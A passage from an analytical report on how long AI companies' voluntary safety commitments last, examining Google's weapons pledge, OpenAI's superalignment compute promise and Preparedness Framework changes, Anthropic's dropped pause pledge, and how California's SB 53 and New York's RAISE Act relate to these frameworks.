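The estimated chance of a concession lasting beyond 20 months is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. One of the five concessions was last checked at 12 months. If it lasted past month 20, the true figure for these five is 60%, and if not, it is 40%. The method assumes that it had the same two-in-three chance as the three still being followed, and two-thirds of 60% plus one-third of 40% is 53%.

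With only five cases, the standard error is about 25 percentage points, so the 7-point correction matters much less than the shortage of data. The method also can't estimate survival beyond month 30, when the last observation ends.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an ending. Suppose the concession last checked at 24 months had been diluted in month 15. If dilution counts as an ending, the calculation becomes 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, and survival falls to 27%. An analyst should publish two figures, one for reversals alone and one that includes dilution.

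When a law starts to require what a company had conceded, a researcher can treat the date the law takes effect as her last check on that concession. This will probably make concessions seem to last slightly less long than they do. Legislators tend to require what most companies already do without much trouble, so the concessions she stops following are likely to be ones that would have lasted.

### Four promises that companies dropped or weakened

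Only the first of the four promises below was clearly won by pressure. The companies made the other three mostly for their own reasons, so those promises are indirect evidence about how long concessions last. A company may keep a voluntary promise longer than a concession because it wanted to make it, or drop it sooner because nobody fought for it and nobody is ready to complain.

#### Google's pledge on weapons

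In 2018 Google faced an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone surveillance. It did not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI uses the company would not pursue. DatacenterDynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* reports that the list covered weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms.

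*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, traces Google's principles to the outcry. *Google Revises AI Principles, Lifting Ban on Weapons and Surveillance Applications* emphasises protests by Google employees. Pressure very likely (about 90%) won the pledge, but much of that pressure came from inside the company.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. When reporters asked why, a spokesperson sent them a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). That could explain why Google wanted to work with democratic armies, but not why it changed its policy when it did, since those armies existed in 2018 too. The government and the market had changed more since then than the principle had. The removal came weeks after Pichai attended Donald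 Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*), and the pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. Commercial interest was probably (about 70%) the main reason for the reversal.

The pledge still lasted more than six years, and the protesters can claim credit for that. How much it achieved depends partly on whether the Pentagon gave the same work to a company with no such pledge.

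#### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The announcement also advertised jobs and mentioned no outside demand, so OpenAI probably (about 85%) made the promise without outside pressure, perhaps to attract researchers.

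Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said executives also routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, later put the team's share at about 1–2%.

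Even this is hard to judge, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team should have received about 4% in its first ten months, so 1–2% was well short. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, 1–2% was roughly on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company.

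The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have openly withdrawn the promise, so it formally counts as diluted. But little of it seems to be left in practice, since OpenAI dissolved the team it had called its "chief basic research bet".

#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, citing the need to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

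Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns.

The framework that OpenAI loosened was mostly a voluntary promise. OpenAI wrote it within months of Anthropic publishing the first such policy and companies promising the White House they would test their models. Outside critics were at most one influence among several.

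The clause weakens the framework on paper, because it allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards without breaking its own policy. Some evidence suggests that the framework still constrains the company. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 partly because a model might have reached the framework's highest danger level.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that committed it not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied pausing if they did not. The nonprofit METR had proposed the general idea. Anthropic says it adopted the policy partly to encourage other companies to do the same, and it probably (about 85%) did so without being forced.

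Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act; politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than safety; and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. In a shorter explanation to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

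The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The 2023 exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the policy's second version broadened it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that version to October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its own clause about rivals. If the broader exception counts as dilution, the original pledge lasted 13 months.

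Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either paused and fallen behind, or used the footnote, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. Williams and Freund thought it better for the company to be open that it was unlikely to keep its promise.

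In its February rewrite, Anthropic dropped one promise but kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. It also moved a stricter standard for protecting model weights from thieves working for foreign states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. A company may still do what it no longer promises to do. Five months after the rewrite, Anthropic halted some testing and training after its security incidents, although it no longer had a pledge requiring it to pause.

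### Do stronger forms last longer?

A company can retract a statement in an afternoon. It can edit a published policy almost as easily, and Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy in the three months after the February rewrite. Breaking a contract risks a lawsuit. Changing a corporate charter takes a formal vote, a regulator can enforce a settlement, and only legislators or courts can remove a statute. One would therefore expect concessions later in this list to last longer. The table compares this expectation with what happened to promises whose outcomes are reasonably clear, including some that companies made without outside pressure.

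| What holds it in place | Promise | Began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | OpenAI: 20% of computing power | July 2023 | Team disbanded after 10 months |
| Statement | OpenAI: bring back GPT-4o | August 2025 | Users were protesting its retirement after six months |
| Published policy | Google: no AI for weapons | 2018 | Reversed after more than six years |
| Published policy | Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | September 2023 | Reversed after 29 months |
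| Written release, similar to a contract | OpenAI: free former staff to criticise it | May 2024 | Apparently in force after 29 months |
| Governing agreement | OpenAI: cap investors' profits | 2019 | Abolished after about six years |
| Settlement | OpenAI: nonprofit control | October 2025 | In force after a year, with weaknesses |
| Statute | California: publish safety frameworks | January 2026 | Less than a year old |

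The two statements failed fastest, as expected. It is too early to tell whether the settlement and the statute will last. Both published policies were also intact after one year, and one of them lasted another five years. OpenAI's profit caps lasted about as long as a list on Google's website, even though the caps were part of a binding agreement.

Comparing the forms is also unfair because some concessions are more expensive than others. Giving a fifth of a company's computing power to safety research is far more expensive than letting former staff speak freely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all justified loosening their promises partly by pointing to what rivals or other countries were doing, which suggests that concessions are most likely to be weakened when they put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Competitive disadvantage could explain the pattern in the table as well as legal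 form does.

A contract also protects the public only if one of its parties wants to enforce it. OpenAI's Pentagon contract has new limits on surveillance, but neither party represents the people under surveillance. Former OpenAI employees, by contrast, have a direct interest in enforcing their own release.

The record is weak evidence that legal force makes concessions last longer. It is perhaps 1.5 times as likely if legal force has this effect as if it does not, which would raise a 50% probability to 60%. A stronger reason to expect the effect is that a company will hesitate to break a promise when somebody can sue. Settlements and statutes will probably (about 80%) outlast statements and policies of similar cost. A good test will come when a settlement or law first stops a company from doing something very profitable.

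### When the law requires what companies used to volunteer

California's governor signed SB 53, the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains this information meets this requirement.

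New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The legislature has already weakened it, which shows that statutes can be diluted too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

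The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a code of practice explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's law and the European code.

#### Why later compliance is poor evidence

When a law requires what a campaign asked for, it becomes harder to tell whether the campaign had a lasting effect. In 2025 critics complained that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, and Google published the cards for its later leading models on the day of release. Suppose that, without a law, Google would publish on time 90% of the time if the criticism had changed its habits and 50% of the time if it had not. Each on-time card would then be 1.8 times as likely if the criticism had worked as if it had not. If a law raises the two figures to 97% and 95%, the ratio falls to 1.02,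 and an on-time card is almost no evidence that the criticism worked.

Only the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, published on 1 August 2025, came before the governor signed the California law. The card for Gemini 3 Pro came after he signed it but before it took effect, when Google had reason to get its procedures ready. The cards from 2026, when the law was in force, are very weak evidence that critics changed Google's habits.

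Researchers can still test campaigners' influence by looking at demands that go beyond the law. PauseAI UK asked Google DeepMind to name the evaluators that tested each model, whereas California law only requires companies to describe how far evaluators were involved. If Google began naming them for every model, the law would not explain the change. The California law also protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, but it does not give former staff a right to criticise their former employer in the press, so OpenAI's 2024 concession on that point remains voluntary.

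#### What the law leaves to the companies

A company subject to the California law can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not specify where a company must set its danger thresholds or require it to pause when a model crosses one. Anthropic could have put its pledge to pause in a framework covered by the law and still removed it in February 2026 by explaining why.

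The company also chooses which of its documents the law covers. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the one covered by California's law and keeps a separate, voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. California can fine a company for failing to follow its framework, but promises that appear only in the voluntary document probably (about 80%) fall outside that rule. The state could still act if a company made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk anywhere. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework.

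The law can sometimes restore what a company has dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. Its later Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections. The European code is very likely (about 85%) the reason, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. So far the restoration is modest. Critics had objected to the loss of compulsory testing, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release.

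### Do concessions delay legislation or prepare it?

One worry is that concessions make laws seem unnecessary. A legislator who hears that every leading company already publishes a safety framework may spend her limited time on another problem. Companies can cite their promises when they lobby against a bill, and the public may lose interest once the worst practice has stopped. On this view, a campaign could end up with a document that the company can rewrite at will instead of a law that binds it.

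Some of the history fits the idea that voluntary promises delay regulation. In 2024, after several companies had published frameworks, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the law he signed a year later. In 2026 the White House answered calls for regulation with a voluntary accord. Neither event shows that the promises caused the delay, because a government that dislikes regulation would have resisted it anyway. Anthropic blames the political climate for the lack of federal progress, but it has spent years promoting voluntary frameworks and has little incentive to blame them.

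But concessions supply the text of laws. The California legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, though not all of them reported enough. New York's legislature adopted almost the same words in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). The published frameworks showed that a legal duty to publish them was practical, but it had to be compulsory because some companies published too little. Williams and Freund likewise regard voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe, and Anthropic says it hoped for this from the start. The frameworks very likely (about 90%) shaped the main duty in the California law.

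The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) names three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. When a company now publishes a framework because the law requires it, those groups have a better claim to credit than anyone who once petitioned the company. The frameworks that companies had already published voluntarily may also have helped the law pass. Without them, there is about an even chance that California would have had no such law by 2026.

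Both sides could be right, because a law that copies what companies already do may also require nothing more. California made publication compulsory but let companies set the danger thresholds and decide whether to pause. New York then reduced its penalties to bring them closer to California's. There is perhaps a 25% chance that, without the voluntary frameworks, at least one of the two states would have passed a stricter law by the end of 2026.

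Records of legislators' reasoning would help settle the dispute. If members who opposed SB 1047 had told colleagues that the companies' own frameworks made the bill unnecessary, the case that the frameworks delayed legislation would be much stronger. If they had objected to the bill's cost and later supported SB 53 because companies were already doing what it required, the frameworks would look more like preparation for legislation.
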